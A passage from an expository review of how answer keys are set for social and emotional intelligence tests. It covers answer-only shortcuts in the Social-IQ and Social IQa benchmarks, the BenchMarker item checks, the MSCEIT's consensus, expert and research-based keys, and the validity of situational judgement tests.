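Guo and colleagues tested what T5-small had learned by changing the options in the development set without retraining the model. They moved right and wrong answers between questions in four ways. When they replaced the right answer, they counted its replacement as correct.

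| Change to the options | Two options | Four options | Version 2.0, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Wrong answers replaced with wrong answers to other questions | 97% | 100% | 60% |
| Wrong answers replaced with right answers to other questions | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Right answer replaced with a wrong answer to another question | 50% | 24% | 24% |
| Right answer replaced with a right answer to another question | 97% | 100% | 62% |

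Using wrong answers from elsewhere made almost no difference. The model could still reject them, so it didn't rely on a contrast between answers written for the same question.

When every option was a right answer to some question, the model's accuracy fell to chance, because it never saw the question and could not tell which option belonged to it. Accuracy also fell to chance when every option was wrong. These two results rule out some other explanations, such as a tendency to pick the option in a certain position, because that tendency would have kept accuracy above chance after the options were swapped.

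The last swap is the most revealing because it made the "correct" option an answer to a different question. A test-taker who understood the video would have no good reason to choose that option, but T5-small chose it almost every time. The model had learned to recognise sentences that look like Social-IQ's right answers, whether or not they answer the question.

None of this depends on whether the annotators agreed on the key. Suppose a printer set every right answer in blue and every wrong answer in red. The key would be exactly as accurate as before, and careful readers would agree on it just as often, but a model could get full marks from the colour alone. Conversely, if someone assigned the keys by tossing a coin, the key would be worthless, but the options would contain no clue to it and the answer-only baseline would score at chance.

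High agreement can be a symptom of bad distractors. In one Social-IQ clip, a woman scolds a man for not doing what he said he would. One option for describing their discussion is "They are having a romantic conversation." Everyone who watches the clip will reject that, which raises the human score. If many wrong answers are this far off, people will agree almost perfectly, and a model may learn to recognize wrong answers of this kind. Social-IQ's 95% human accuracy therefore doesn't show that its options are free of the clues its answer-only baseline uses. People can use such clues too, and can do well on some job-selection tests without reading the situations.

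### Borrowing the wrong answers

Guo and colleagues' repair, DeSIQ, replaces every wrong option with the right answer to another question. One version takes these answers from questions about a different video, and the other from questions about the same video. Because every option was written as a right answer, looking like one no longer sets the correct option apart. Sap and colleagues borrowed answers in a similar way for Social IQa.

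The repair removed most of the problem. With two options, T5-small's answer-only baseline fell from 100% to about 50% in both versions. With four options, it fell to between 29% and 36%, depending on the model's design and the source of the borrowed answers. Chance is 25%, so a small clue may remain. For version 2.0, the baseline fell to 28%.

Models that were also given the question, but processed it separately from the options, scored at most about 61% with two options. T5-small read the question and options together, so it could check whether an answer fitted the question. It scored 73% without any information from the video on the two-option version that borrows from other videos, and 77% with the video. Nearly nine tenths of its improvement over guessing came from the question and options.

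The repaired test probably measures, in part, whether an answer is on topic. One Social-IQ question is "Who seems to be the most excited person about the clown?" If only one option mentions a clown, a model can pick it without seeing the video. The form of an answer can also help. About 18% of Social-IQ's questions begin with "is" or "does", and an answer that starts with "yes" fits them better than one that starts with "because". Matching an answer to a question is a language skill, but a model could do it equally well for questions that have nothing to do with social situations.

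Some of the 73% may reflect general social knowledge, such as knowing what usually upsets people. The experiment can't separate this from topic matching. Either way, the model hasn't learned anything about the particular people in the video, which is what Zadeh and colleagues designed the questions to test.

The video might still matter more than the rise from 73% to 77% suggests, because these small models may have been bad at using it. In the four-option version, adding the video raised T5-small's accuracy from 62% to 73%. On the repaired version 2.0, the model scored 57% with the question and options, 69% with the video added and 74% with the soundtrack added instead. But it scored only 38% when it received the transcript, video and soundtrack together. Extra information can't make the questions harder, so the training must have gone badly in that case. Guo and colleagues ran every experiment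 once, with a single random seed, so differences of a few points may be due to chance in training, though chance could hardly explain the original 100%.

Borrowing wrong options from other questions about the same video makes topic matching harder. With two options, T5-small scored 63% when it read the question and options together, and 66% with the video. But, as in Social IQa, some borrowed answers may also fit the new question. In the clip with the scolding, another question asks why the woman seems so overwhelmed. An answer saying that she blames the man in the white shirt would correctly describe their discussion, and many viewers would also accept it as a reason for her distress. Guo and colleagues don't report a human score for the repaired test or a human check of the borrowed answers. Without such a check, we can't tell how many of the model answers still marked wrong are actually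 wrong.

### When answering without the question is harmless

A high answer-only baseline isn't always as bad as Social-IQ's. In the BenchMarker study, Balepur and colleagues describe a list of options made up of a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because soda is the only drink, a shortcut unrelated to the question. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, since the other three items are hard to dispose of, and choose the can for that reason. The second route is much less worrying, because the model has reconstructed the question and used the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

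BenchMarker tries to tell the two apart. Three leading models of 2025 answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. GPT-5, one of the three, also judges whether each guess matches the real question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. It didn't cover Social-IQ, but T5-small's choice of answers to unrelated questions would clearly count as harmful.

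BenchMarker also checks each item against 19 rules for writing exam questions, drawn from research on nursing exams. Some concern clarity, such as stating the whole problem in the question. Others concern giveaways. "Who has blood and parents?" breaks one of these when the options are a person, a blood bank, a vein, capillaries and a hospital, because only a person has parents. The rules that every distractor should be plausible and that there should be exactly one best answer are especially relevant to social tests. Educators consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more of the 19 rules.

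The table gives BenchMarker's results for Social IQa and three tests of general common sense. PIQA questions are about how to do everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag questions are about how a short description continues.

| Test | Options per item | Right from the options alone | Counted as shortcuts | Break two or more writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 3 | 52% | 23% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 14% | 4% | 96% |
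| PIQA | 2 | 88% | 20% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 84% | 14% | 100% |

The difference between the two middle columns is the share of items where the models also worked out the question, which was 29% for Social IQa. On the other 71% of items, they were right about 32% of the time (23 out of 71), roughly what guessing among three options would give. Many of Social IQa's apparent shortcuts may therefore be lucky guesses. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 47%, where guessing would give 25%, so its options probably contain clues. Other models averaged 80% on the full Social IQa items both with and without apparent shortcuts, which is consistent with lucky guessing on that benchmark.

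BenchMarker's distinction between harmful and harmless is less reassuring for social tests than for general knowledge tests. If a model guesses that a question is about why someone is upset and picks the most common reason, BenchMarker could count that as harmless, but the answer is supposed to depend on what happened in the video. A better check for such tests would be whether the model could have known the answer without the video, even if it guessed the question correctly.

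The writing figures are also open to doubt. The best judge models agreed only moderately with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.53 for writing errors and 0.61 for shortcuts. Some of the rules also suit exams better than stories. One forbids unnecessary information, which Balepur and colleagues illustrate with a story in which Alex takes Sasha's daughter to a playground. Picking out the details that matter is arguably part of understanding people, so the figures don't show that 95% of Social IQa is unusable. Still, the models averaged 97% on the about 50 Social IQa items that broke fewer than two rules and 79% on the rest. Poor writing may account for many of their apparent social mistakes, although 50 items is a small sample.

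### Absurd options and second right answers

If a wrong option is absurd, test-takers can reject it without understanding the situation, but making it more plausible also makes it more likely to be a second right answer. Palta and colleagues found that the second-best option in Social IQa often seemed reasonable.

An example in the DeSIQ paper shows how close a distractor can be to the keyed answer. The question is why a blonde man seems sad. The keyed answer is that another man doesn't want his children raised with religion, and the distractor is that he doesn't get along with the other man. All three models in the example chose the distractor when given only the question and options, and the keyed answer when also given the transcript. The distractor works well in that respect, because it is tempting until the test-taker knows what the men said. But two men who disagree about something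 so important may also not be getting along, so a viewer could reasonably defend either answer.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that every item has two options. In a share *a* of the items the distractor is absurd, and in another share *d* it is as good an answer as the key. Someone who knows nothing about the situations can reject the absurd options and guess on everything else. Someone who understands every situation perfectly still has to guess when both options are right. Their expected scores are:

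score without the situations = (1 + a) / 2

score with perfect understanding = 1 − d / 2

difference = (1 − a − d) / 2

The test measures understanding only through the difference in scores between people who understand and people who don't. Absurd distractors and distractors that are second right answers reduce that difference equally. If 60% of the distractors are absurd and none is a second right answer, scores can range from 80% to 100%. If a repair turns every absurd distractor into a second right answer, they can range from 50% to 70%. The repaired test looks much harder because everyone's score has dropped by 30 points, but it is no better at distinguishing people who understand from people who don't.

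Something like this happened with MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of the academic knowledge test MMLU that includes some distractors written by language models. BenchMarker reports that average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with distractors that were actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one item asks how an element's atomic number changes and has the answer "zero", but a model-written option marked wrong, "does not change", is also correct.

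GoldenSwag, a revision of HellaSwag, cut the share of items with several correct answers from 18% to 4% but raised the share with grammatical mismatches from 68% to 79%. Language models have not reliably fixed such flaws either. Balepur and colleagues gave three models the errors that BenchMarker had found in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and more than half of the rewritten items had a new error.

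A test can have both problems. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a language model review all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set. The review found implausible distractors in 85.1% of the items and several correct answers in 8.0%. When the researchers removed the question text, about 68% of the tested models' answers stayed the same. Many of these answers were wrong, so the models can't simply have memorised the key.

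Careful editing by hand doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Global PIQA is a manually corrected, multilingual version of PIQA, and its English distractors have fewer grammatical errors than the original's. The model that Chizhov and colleagues tested on it scored 85% with the questions and 80% without them, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the model's success without the questions could be harmless, since good advice about a physical task often sounds sensible on its own. But the five-point difference is little evidence that the model needed the questions.

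A more promising design is to write two situations for the same pair of options, with a different option correct in each. A model given only the options can't tell the two items apart, and if it always picks the same option, it gets exactly one item right, whatever clues the wording contains. The writers also have to find a situation that fits each option, which discourages absurd distractors. For example, "proud" might be right if Ash had studied hard for the retake, and "relieved" if Ash had barely passed and would otherwise have lost a scholarship. But someone in the second situation could also feel proud, so people would still need to rate each option separately to make sure that only one is a good answer.

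## The MSCEIT: consensus, experts and evidence as sources of the key

Even with better answer options, someone has to decide which one is right. Psychologists have argued for more than two decades about who that should be for the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which researchers use to study how well people reason about emotions and some employers use in recruitment. At different times, its developers have defended an answer key based on the general public's responses, one based on emotion researchers' responses and, since 2025, one that a panel works out from published studies.

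The original test has 141 items in eight tasks. In one task, people rate how much of an emotion a photographed face shows, from 1 (not at all present) to 5. In others, they judge which moods would help with a piece of work, which emotions combine to make a more complex one, or how well various responses would deal with an emotional situation. It isn't obvious what would make 3 a better answer than 2 when rating the happiness in a face.

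### Why the public might know

*Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2001) defends the public's answers by arguing that emotional information concerns people's relations with one another, such as a threat that causes fear or a blocked goal that causes anger. Emotional expression evolved, and people learn more about it from those around them, so human beings have probably reached a consensus about many emotional meanings. On this view, experts on emotion are largely people who know the consensus more precisely than others do. Physics, by contrast, applies to rocks and distant galaxies, and untrained people are often wrong about it. For example, many young children think that heavy objects fall faster than light ones.

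The argument conflates two ideas. Some emotional meanings are conventions, like the meanings of words. English speakers collectively determine what "resentment" means, so a large vote on which feelings it involves can't be far wrong. But whether a man in a photograph is happy doesn't depend on what they think. If they usually judge such photographs correctly, that is because they have had a lot of practice with faces, and their vote is only evidence of what he feels, which can mislead.

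Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, argue that consensus can supply the key when convention determines the correct answers. Their example is a vocabulary test for American colonists before Noah Webster compiled his dictionary. Professors at Oxford and Cambridge would have been the obvious experts, but they might well have rejected American words such as "hickory" and "skunk". A representative sample of colonists would have given a better key. Legree and colleagues argue that emotional intelligence is at a similar stage, with no agreed body of knowledge and no certified experts.

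The comparison with vocabulary suits some MSCEIT tasks much better than others. Naming the simpler emotions that make up a complex one is close to a vocabulary question, but whether a remark would calm an angry colleague depends on the colleague, regardless of what English speakers agree on.

### Turning votes into scores

There are two common ways to score answers against a norm group, the sample of people who supply the key. *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) illustrates both with a photograph of a face and four possible emotions.

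| Answer | Share of the norm group | Proportion score | Mode score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sad | 60% | 0.60 | 1 |
| Scared | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Angry | 15% | 0.15 | 0 |

Mode scoring gives full credit for the most common answer and none for the others, as the majority key in Social IQa does. Proportion scoring, which the MSCEIT uses, gives each answer a score equal to the share of people who chose it, so the less popular answer to a close question still earns partial credit. If 60% of the public says Ash feels relieved and 40% says proud, someone who answers "proud" gets 0.4 under proportion scoring and 0 under mode scoring.

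Proportion scoring also gives more weight to easy items. Someone who picks the less popular answer on a 60–40 item loses 0.2 points, but someone who disagrees with a 95% majority loses at least 0.9. A high total therefore comes mostly from avoiding unusual answers to easy questions. This scoring might identify people who badly misread emotions, but it is a poor way to find the most perceptive ones.

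### Twenty-one experts and 2,112 other people

If experts choose the same answers as the public, the public's answers look more trustworthy. The first attempt to show this used an earlier test, the MEIS, with two of the test's authors as the experts. The psychologists Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews then found that general scores based on the expert and public keys correlated at only .26. Mayer and colleagues replied in 2001 that a statistical transformation had lowered this figure from .48, and that two people could hardly produce the best possible expert key. But even without the transformation, scores for perceiving emotions based on the two keys correlated at only .02.

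In *Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0*, Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2003) recruited 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion as experts and compared their answers with those of 2,112 people from the general sample. The scoring keys based on the two groups' answers correlated at .91. When the researchers scored the same people with each key, the scores correlated at .98.

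The experts also agreed with one another more than the public did. Legree and colleagues report a kappa of .43 for the experts and kappas of .31 and .38 for two samples of the public. The experts' advantage was clearest where research gives clearer answers, such as on emotions in faces. On the tasks about using emotions, they agreed less than the public. The experts' kappa is well below the .70 for Social IQa's crowdworkers, though it is harder to agree on neighbouring points of a five-point scale than on three separate answers.

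It is tempting to conclude from the .98 that the public's answers are correct, but the figure can't support that.

Expert and consensus keys can disagree on particular items even when the total scores they produce are highly correlated. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, gave the test to 729 people in French-speaking Belgium. On 12 of the 141 items, scores from the expert key and scores from the majority's answers were negatively correlated or nearly uncorrelated, although the correlations for whole sections of the test were between .94 and .99.

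The 21 experts would also have matched the public if they had had no special knowledge. If 21 random members of the public had looked at Barchard and Russell's photograph, "sad" would have been their most popular answer about 98% of the time, because 60% of the public chooses it. Only the experts' higher agreement with each other distinguishes them from a random sample, and people who have read the same textbooks may agree more even if the textbooks are wrong.

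Mayer and colleagues explain the match between expert and consensus answers by suggesting that experts acquire their expertise partly by studying what most people think. If so, the experts' answers aren't an independent check on the consensus, which further weakens the match as evidence. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the match is evidence of reliability more than of validity. Wilhelm likewise judged that it was not yet enough to justify the scoring.

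Fiori and colleagues suspect that the items got worse as the correlation rose from .26 to .98, because questions on which experts know better than the public would have lowered it. They recommend choosing items on which the two groups differ somewhat. Part of the rise must come from the move from two experts to 21, since two people's answers are noisy, so neither correlation is much evidence of whether the keys were right.

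### When a crowd can stand in for experts

Legree and colleagues, most of whom worked for the US Army's research institute, offer a more general defence of consensus scoring. In their model, complete novices answer almost at random, and as people gain experience, their answers cluster more tightly around the same average. Experts' answers therefore vary less than those of moderately experienced people but have the same centre, so the average of a large, moderately experienced group should match that of a small expert group.

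Their army data fit this well. In a test of supervisory skill with 362 possible actions, keys from 88 experts and 1,891 soldiers correlated at .89. In a test of military leadership, the average ratings of 355 cadets correlated at .96 with those of 50 lieutenant colonels who had served for about 18 years. Even the averages of the lowest-scoring quarter of the cadets correlated at .85 with the colonels'.

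Legree and colleagues state that the model holds only if people's errors are not systematic. The error in a group's average has a random part and a systematic part.

error of the average = error that everyone shares + average of the individual errors

If people's individual errors are independent, their combined effect on the key shrinks with the square root of the group's size. For 2,112 people, it is typically about 1/46 of one person's individual error. Any error the whole group shares doesn't shrink. If experts share it too, their key will match the public's and both will be wrong, so comparing the two keys can't reveal it.

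Comparing consensus scores with outcomes might help show whether they are valid. Legree and colleagues describe a test of driving knowledge that asked soldiers how much a driver should slow down under 14 conditions, such as snow, a head cold or worry about money. The key was the average answer, and soldiers lost points for each mile per hour their answer differed from it. Those with better scores had been at fault in slightly fewer crashes. The strongest correlation was −.20, for items about the driver's emotional or physical state. That accounts for only 4% of the variation in at-fault crashes, but crashes are hard to predict, and the result links a consensus score to actual crashes.

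It doesn't show that the average answer is the safest one. On average, the soldiers would slow down by 8.4 miles per hour when upset about family finances. Someone who would slow down by 15 loses the same 6.6 points as someone who would slow down by 1.8, although the first driver may well be safer. The total score can predict crashes even if the key is too low or too high, because reckless people give strange answers.

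### Items that most people get wrong

Intelligence tests use hard questions, which most people get wrong, to tell very able people from moderately able ones. A consensus key can reverse the scoring of such a question by treating the most common wrong answer as correct. In 2001, Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a question about why Billy beat up Bobby, with three possible answers: Billy was unhappy about himself, felt very good about himself, or was afraid. They thought that most people would choose unhappiness, though research at the time suggested that bullies tend to have high self-esteem.

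Suppose that 70% of the public chooses unhappiness, 20% high self-esteem and 10% fear, and that high self-esteem is correct, as the research indicates. Someone who knows the research gets 0.2 for this item, and someone who shares the common misconception gets 0.7. Add nine easy items on which 90% of people are right. A person who answers all ten correctly scores 9 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 8.3, while a person who always gives the most popular answer scores 9 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 8.8, the highest possible score.

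Mayer and colleagues replied that researchers are reluctant to overrule the public in such cases because psychological findings are contentious and often reversed by later work. That is a fair reason for caution about the bullying item, but a weak reason to mark the popular answer correct, since a test designer who doesn't know the answer can leave the question out.

Consensus can identify the right answer even when most people get an item wrong. If 30% of people know the answer to a five-option question and the others spread evenly over the rest, each wrong option gets 17.5%, so the right answer is still the most common. Consensus fails when enough people make the same mistake. Fake smiles may be an example. In a 2012 critique of the MSCEIT that Fiori and colleagues discuss, the psychologist Maul argued that only a small group of experts can reliably spot them, and that what most people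 say about emotions may reflect folk theories that are widely shared but false. If so, the most emotionally intelligent people would be among the few who recognise a fake smile, and a consensus key would penalise them for it.

Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews had a related worry that the test might measure conformity, so an artist who finds an original way to express a feeling might score badly. Mayer and colleagues replied that finding the accepted answer is different from being conventional. They argued that people also do well on a reading test by getting the same point from a passage as everyone else, and that playing off key doesn't make a composer creative. They added that parts of intelligence tests rely on judgement too. A team of scorers decided how much credit each kind of answer deserved on the Wechsler scale's vocabulary and comprehension questions.

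These replies show that a high scorer needn't be a conformist. But people who disagree about a photograph often lack anything like the text that readers can check when they disagree about a passage. Wilhelm also reports that people who retook the older MEIS did worse on nine of its twelve tasks and the same on the other three, whereas people usually improve when they retake an ability test. One study of an older test can't settle the question, but it gives some reason to doubt that such scores behave like those of an ordinary ability test.

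In *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012), a reply to Maul, Mayer, Salovey and Caruso defended the test's scoring. They reanalysed its standardisation sample of 5,000 people, argued that many published reliability figures are too low, and collected evidence from four articles on how the MSCEIT relates to other tests. The reliability argument helps establish whether the test measures something consistently, and the comparisons with other tests help establish whether what it measures resembles emotional intelligence, but neither shows that the popular answer to an item is correct.

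MSCEIT scores predict some things outside the test. Wilhelm cites a study in which they predicted socially deviant behaviour after the researchers controlled for personality and verbal ability. In other data, people with higher scores received fewer peer nominations for aggression. As with the driving test, though, the scores could predict these things mainly by identifying people who give very unusual answers.

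### Did the ablest people give the best answers?

Fiori and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in the test answers. They used item response theory, which estimates each person's ability from all their answers and then models how likely people at each ability level are to give each answer to an item. They gave 2 points for the experts' preferred answer, 1 for a neighbouring answer on the five-point scale and 0 for any other. If an item works well for people of high ability, the ablest people should be the most likely to get 2 points.

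Fiori and colleagues' results suggest that full marks on most MSCEIT items didn't require much ability. People of average and high ability gave the same answers, and the test distinguished best between people more than one standard deviation below the mean. The results don't show that able people chose worse answers, because the study's main model assumes that the chance of getting full marks rises with ability. Fiori and colleagues conclude that the test suits clinical groups with low expected scores, but that employers can't rely on it to separate average candidates from excellent ones.

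In the tasks on perceiving emotions, the most common rating was 1, meaning that the emotion was not present at all, on 15 of 20 items about faces and 28 of 30 about pictures. Someone who chose 1 every time would match the most common answer on 43 of 50 items. Most of those ratings may be right, since a cheerful face usually shows no fear or disgust, but giving them takes little insight.

The study can't show whether the experts were wrong about any item, because it estimated people's ability from their agreement with the same experts. If the experts and the public made the same mistake on an item, the item would still look sound as long as people who agreed with the experts on other items also agreed with them on that one.

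### Who belongs to the majority

A consensus key also depends on who is in the norm group. If women and men tend to read an expression differently and the group contains more women, the women's usual answer becomes the key. Barchard and Russell show that mode scoring is biased against smaller groups whenever their usual answers differ from those of the larger group.

The effect is easy to calculate for two of their imaginary groups. In group A, 50% of people choose the first of four answers, 25% choose the second and 12.5% choose each of the other two. In group B, 40% choose the first answer and 60% choose the second. The table shows the average scores when the key comes from both groups combined and one group makes up 90% of the total.

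| | Group A is 10% of the norm group | Group A is 90% of the norm group |
|---|---|---|
| Mode scoring, group A | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mode scoring, group B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Proportion scoring, group A | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Proportion scoring, group B | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Under mode scoring, group B is 35 points ahead when it is the majority and 10 points behind when it is the minority, although everyone's answers are the same in both columns.

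Barchard and Russell prefer proportion scoring because it doesn't necessarily disadvantage the smaller group. Group A does indeed score slightly higher as the minority. They go on to say that there is no reason to expect smaller groups to lose out usually, except where the groups disagree completely or nearly so. That is too optimistic, because group B loses far more as a minority than group A gains. In general, when group A's share of the norm group rises, its average changes relative to group B's by

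change in A's share × Σ (share of A choosing an answer − share of B choosing it)²

The sum is over the possible answers. Because its terms are squares, it is positive unless the two groups answer identically, so a group's relative position improves as its share grows. In this example the sum is 0.164 and the share rises by 0.8, so group A gains 0.13 on group B. That gain is much smaller than the 0.45 under mode scoring, but it is still a bias towards the majority.

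Test developers could score each group against its own members, but this assumes that all groups understand emotions equally well. Using sex or ethnicity to score a test may also be illegal in hiring. An expert key could avoid both problems if the experts know better than the public. But if the experts' answers differ by group in the same way as the public's, mode scoring favours whichever group has more members among the experts.

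### The MSCEIT 2 and "veridical" scoring

Two decades after defending consensus scoring, the MSCEIT's developers presented a new test in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025). It uses what they call veridical scoring, a term that their critics Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews had suggested in 2001. The developers base the items on emotion research. Experts then consult a collection of key studies, discuss the answers and possible misreadings, and decide as a group. Items on which they can't agree are removed.

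The authors considered two other replacements. One was to ask the person shown how they felt, but this works only for some questions, and some people's reactions are idiosyncratic. The other was to derive the answers from a single theory of emotion. They rejected this because no theory is universally accepted, and even good theories fit the evidence imperfectly.

Eight psychologists who had published research on the subject set the new key. They worked in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, and received a 12- to 22-page manual on the literature for each of the test's four areas. Each psychologist marked every option for 159 items as deserving full, partial or no credit, and the group then discussed the disagreements. After a pilot, the research team sent back eight items that looked unclear or wrongly scored, and the panel discarded six.

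| Study | Participants | Purpose | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 adults | Try out the questions | Clearer instructions and simpler questions |
| 2 | 8 psychologists | Set the key | A group decision on each item |
| 3 | 523 US adults | Pilot the test | 111 items, with a reliability of .93 |
| 4 | 3,000 US and Canadian adults | Establish norms | 83 items, with a reliability of .88 |
| 5 | 221 online participants | Compare it with the old test | A corrected correlation of .69 |

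The total score's reliability is fairly close to the maximum of 1, but the scale for connecting emotions with sensations and other experiences reached only .56. Mayer and colleagues had predicted that a single general ability would explain the answers in Study 4, but that model didn't fit well enough, while one with four closely related abilities did. People's ratings of their own emotional intelligence had almost no relation to their scores (a correlation of −.07).

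The new test is still less precise for high scorers. On its scale, where the average is 100, the 95% interval is about 115 to 145 for a score of 130 and about 76 to 94 for a score of 85. Mayer and colleagues had tried to make the precision more even, so easy consensus items can't fully explain the old test's weakness for high scorers.

Scores on the new and old MSCEIT correlated at .69 after corrections for unreliability and a narrow range of scores. This doesn't show how much the new key affected scores, let alone whether it is more accurate, because the new version also replaced all the items, added question types and changed most of the answer formats. The correlation was .93 for understanding emotions but .29 for connecting emotions. To isolate the effect of the key and judge its accuracy, researchers would have to score the same items with both keys and look closely at the ones where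 the keys differ.

The change of method is an improvement in one respect, because the panel now has to answer a critic who produces a better study. Critics of the first 21 experts' opinions could only object that other experts might disagree. A panel that relies on studies could key the bullying item to high self-esteem even if most people disagreed, and revise the key if later research pointed the other way.

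Even so, the key still depends heavily on the panel's opinions. Studies report what tends to happen in groups of people, and the panel has to judge what follows for the character in an item. Discarding items on which the experts disagree removes some bad questions, but it also guarantees that they agree on the rest. The researchers later withdrew partial credit for the video items because these were too easy, which made the scores more useful statistically but added no evidence about the people in the videos. Of the 153 items left after the panel's review, 16 did not correlate positively with the general ability that the others measured. People who agreed with the panel on other items were no more likely to agree with it on these. The researchers sensibly dropped them, but such items could be confusing, measure something else or be ones the panel got wrong.

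Fiori and colleagues had objected that the best response to an item on managing emotions depends on what the person wants. For example, hiding anger from a boss may protect the relationship but do nothing for the employee's self-esteem. The new items specify the emotional result to aim for, which at least makes the question definite. The panel can use research to judge which approaches usually work, but none of the five studies tried the responses on anyone to see whether the keyed one worked better than the others.

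Mayer and colleagues expect the MSCEIT 2 to predict outcomes such as job performance at least as well as the old test, but they haven't yet tested this. The test's publisher paid for the research, and the three people the test is named after receive royalties from it. The raw data aren't publicly available because releasing them could compromise the test. It would therefore be especially useful for independent researchers to give real pairs of people the situations from the managing items, assign one person's responses at random and record how the other felt afterwards.

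## Situational judgement tests: expert keys checked against job performance

The developers of the MSCEIT 2 have not yet compared its scores with job performance, but researchers have made that comparison many times for situational judgement tests, a related format. These tests describe problems that come up at work and offer several responses to each. Test-takers pick the best response or the one they would choose. Employers use the tests for hiring and medical schools use them for admissions, so researchers can look up how the test-takers did afterwards.

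Lievens, in *Assessing Medical Students' Interpersonal Skills and Their Predictive Value*, gives an item from the medical admission exam in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. A physician wants a patient to take painkillers when she starts physiotherapy. She answers that her earlier treatments didn't help and that she is opposed to taking any medication. The candidate has to choose the physician's best reaction:

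- ask whether she knows something else that would relieve the pain
- give her the scientific evidence that painkillers will help
- agree that she needn't take them now, but stress the importance of the physiotherapy
- warn her that she needs a different attitude for her own good

Experts chose the exam's correct answers by consensus. Most people would reject the last option, but each of the other three might work with some patients. The experts' agreement can't show which of those three would leave this patient in less pain or make her more likely to finish her physiotherapy.

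### Expert keys and empirical keys

Some situational judgement tests base their keys on theory or job performance data instead of expert judgement. Designers who start from a theory write each option to express a trait, such as agreeableness, and give credit according to what the theory implies about that trait. Others use empirical keying, in which they give the items to current employees whose job performance is already known and credit the options that better performers choose more often than poorer performers do.

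Expert and empirical keys can disagree. In an invented item, it is noon and your colleague Dana hasn't sent the sales figures you need for a client meeting at three o'clock. Ten experienced managers and 200 employees each choose the response they think is best. Half of the employees have above-average ratings from their supervisors.

| Response | Experts | Better-rated employees | Lower-rated employees | Difference |
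|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to help Dana finish | 2 of 10 | 10% | 20% | −10 points |
| Tell the manager | 0 of 10 | 5% | 15% | −10 points |
| Ask Dana what is holding her up and agree on a time | 7 of 10 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Pull rough figures from the database yourself | 1 of 10 | 40% | 20% | +20 points |

Under the expert key, the correct answer is to ask Dana. Both groups of employees choose that answer equally often, so an employer learns nothing about performance by crediting it, even though it may well be good advice. Under the empirical key, the correct answer is to pull the figures yourself.

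An empirical key is closer to an outcome label than an expert key is, but the developer still hasn't observed what happens when someone pulls the figures. The data only show that people who choose this response have better ratings overall, which could be true even if the response isn't the best thing to do. Perhaps employees who know the database well are better at their jobs and also more likely to think of using it. A less skilled employee who did the same might take the wrong figures to the meeting.

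The developer also has to test an empirical key on people whose answers weren't used to set it. Suppose a test has 30 items, each with four equally popular options, and no answer is related to performance. Among 200 employees, the better-performing half will still differ slightly from the other half on each option by chance. If the developer credits the option in each item with the largest difference in favour of the better half, that half will choose it about 7 percentage points more often on average. Over 30 items, this gives them a lead of about 2.2 points, and the score will correlate at about .42 with being in the better half. In a new sample, the expected correlation is zero.

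Some evidence suggests that empirical keys predict performance better than keys based on reasoning alone. Vrijdags (2022), in *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection*, reports results from a re-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues of hiring research. Biodata questionnaires, which ask about applicants' backgrounds and past experience, correlated at .38 with job performance when they had empirical keys and at .22 when developers had reasoned out the keys. The two sets of questionnaires may differ in other ways, and neither consists of situational judgement tests, which had an average correlation of .26.

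### How well the scores predict job performance

McDaniel, Morgeson and colleagues (2001), in *Use of situational judgment tests to predict job performance*, pooled 102 correlations covering 10,640 people and concluded that the tests had useful levels of validity. *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* reports average correlations of .20 to .30 with outcomes such as job performance, interpersonal skills and leadership.

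Results vary a lot around these averages. *Situational Judgment Tests* (Christian, Edwards and Bradley, 2010) sorted the tests by what they assess and found that tests of teamwork and leadership predicted overall job performance relatively well. Its corrected correlations ranged from .06 to .50, as Slaughter (2013) reports.

A correlation of .26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average scores will also perform above average, compared with 42% of people with below-average scores. The scores are a weak basis for judging one applicant, but they can be useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people.

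Summaries in this field usually report corrected correlations, which are higher than the raw ones. One common correction allows for the fact that supervisors' ratings are noisy:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

If a test correlates at .20 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, and two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate at .50, correcting for the unreliability of the ratings gives .20 / √.50, or .28. Employers can rate only the people they hired, whose test scores usually vary less than those of all applicants. If the standard deviation of their scores is half as large, correcting for this range restriction raises a raw correlation of .20 to .38.

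The raw figure measures how well the test predicted the available ratings of the people who were hired. The corrected figure estimates how well the test would have predicted perfectly reliable ratings of everyone who applied. The corrected figure is closer to what an employer choosing among applicants wants to know, but it depends on assumptions about applicants whose work nobody observed.

### Medical students nine years later

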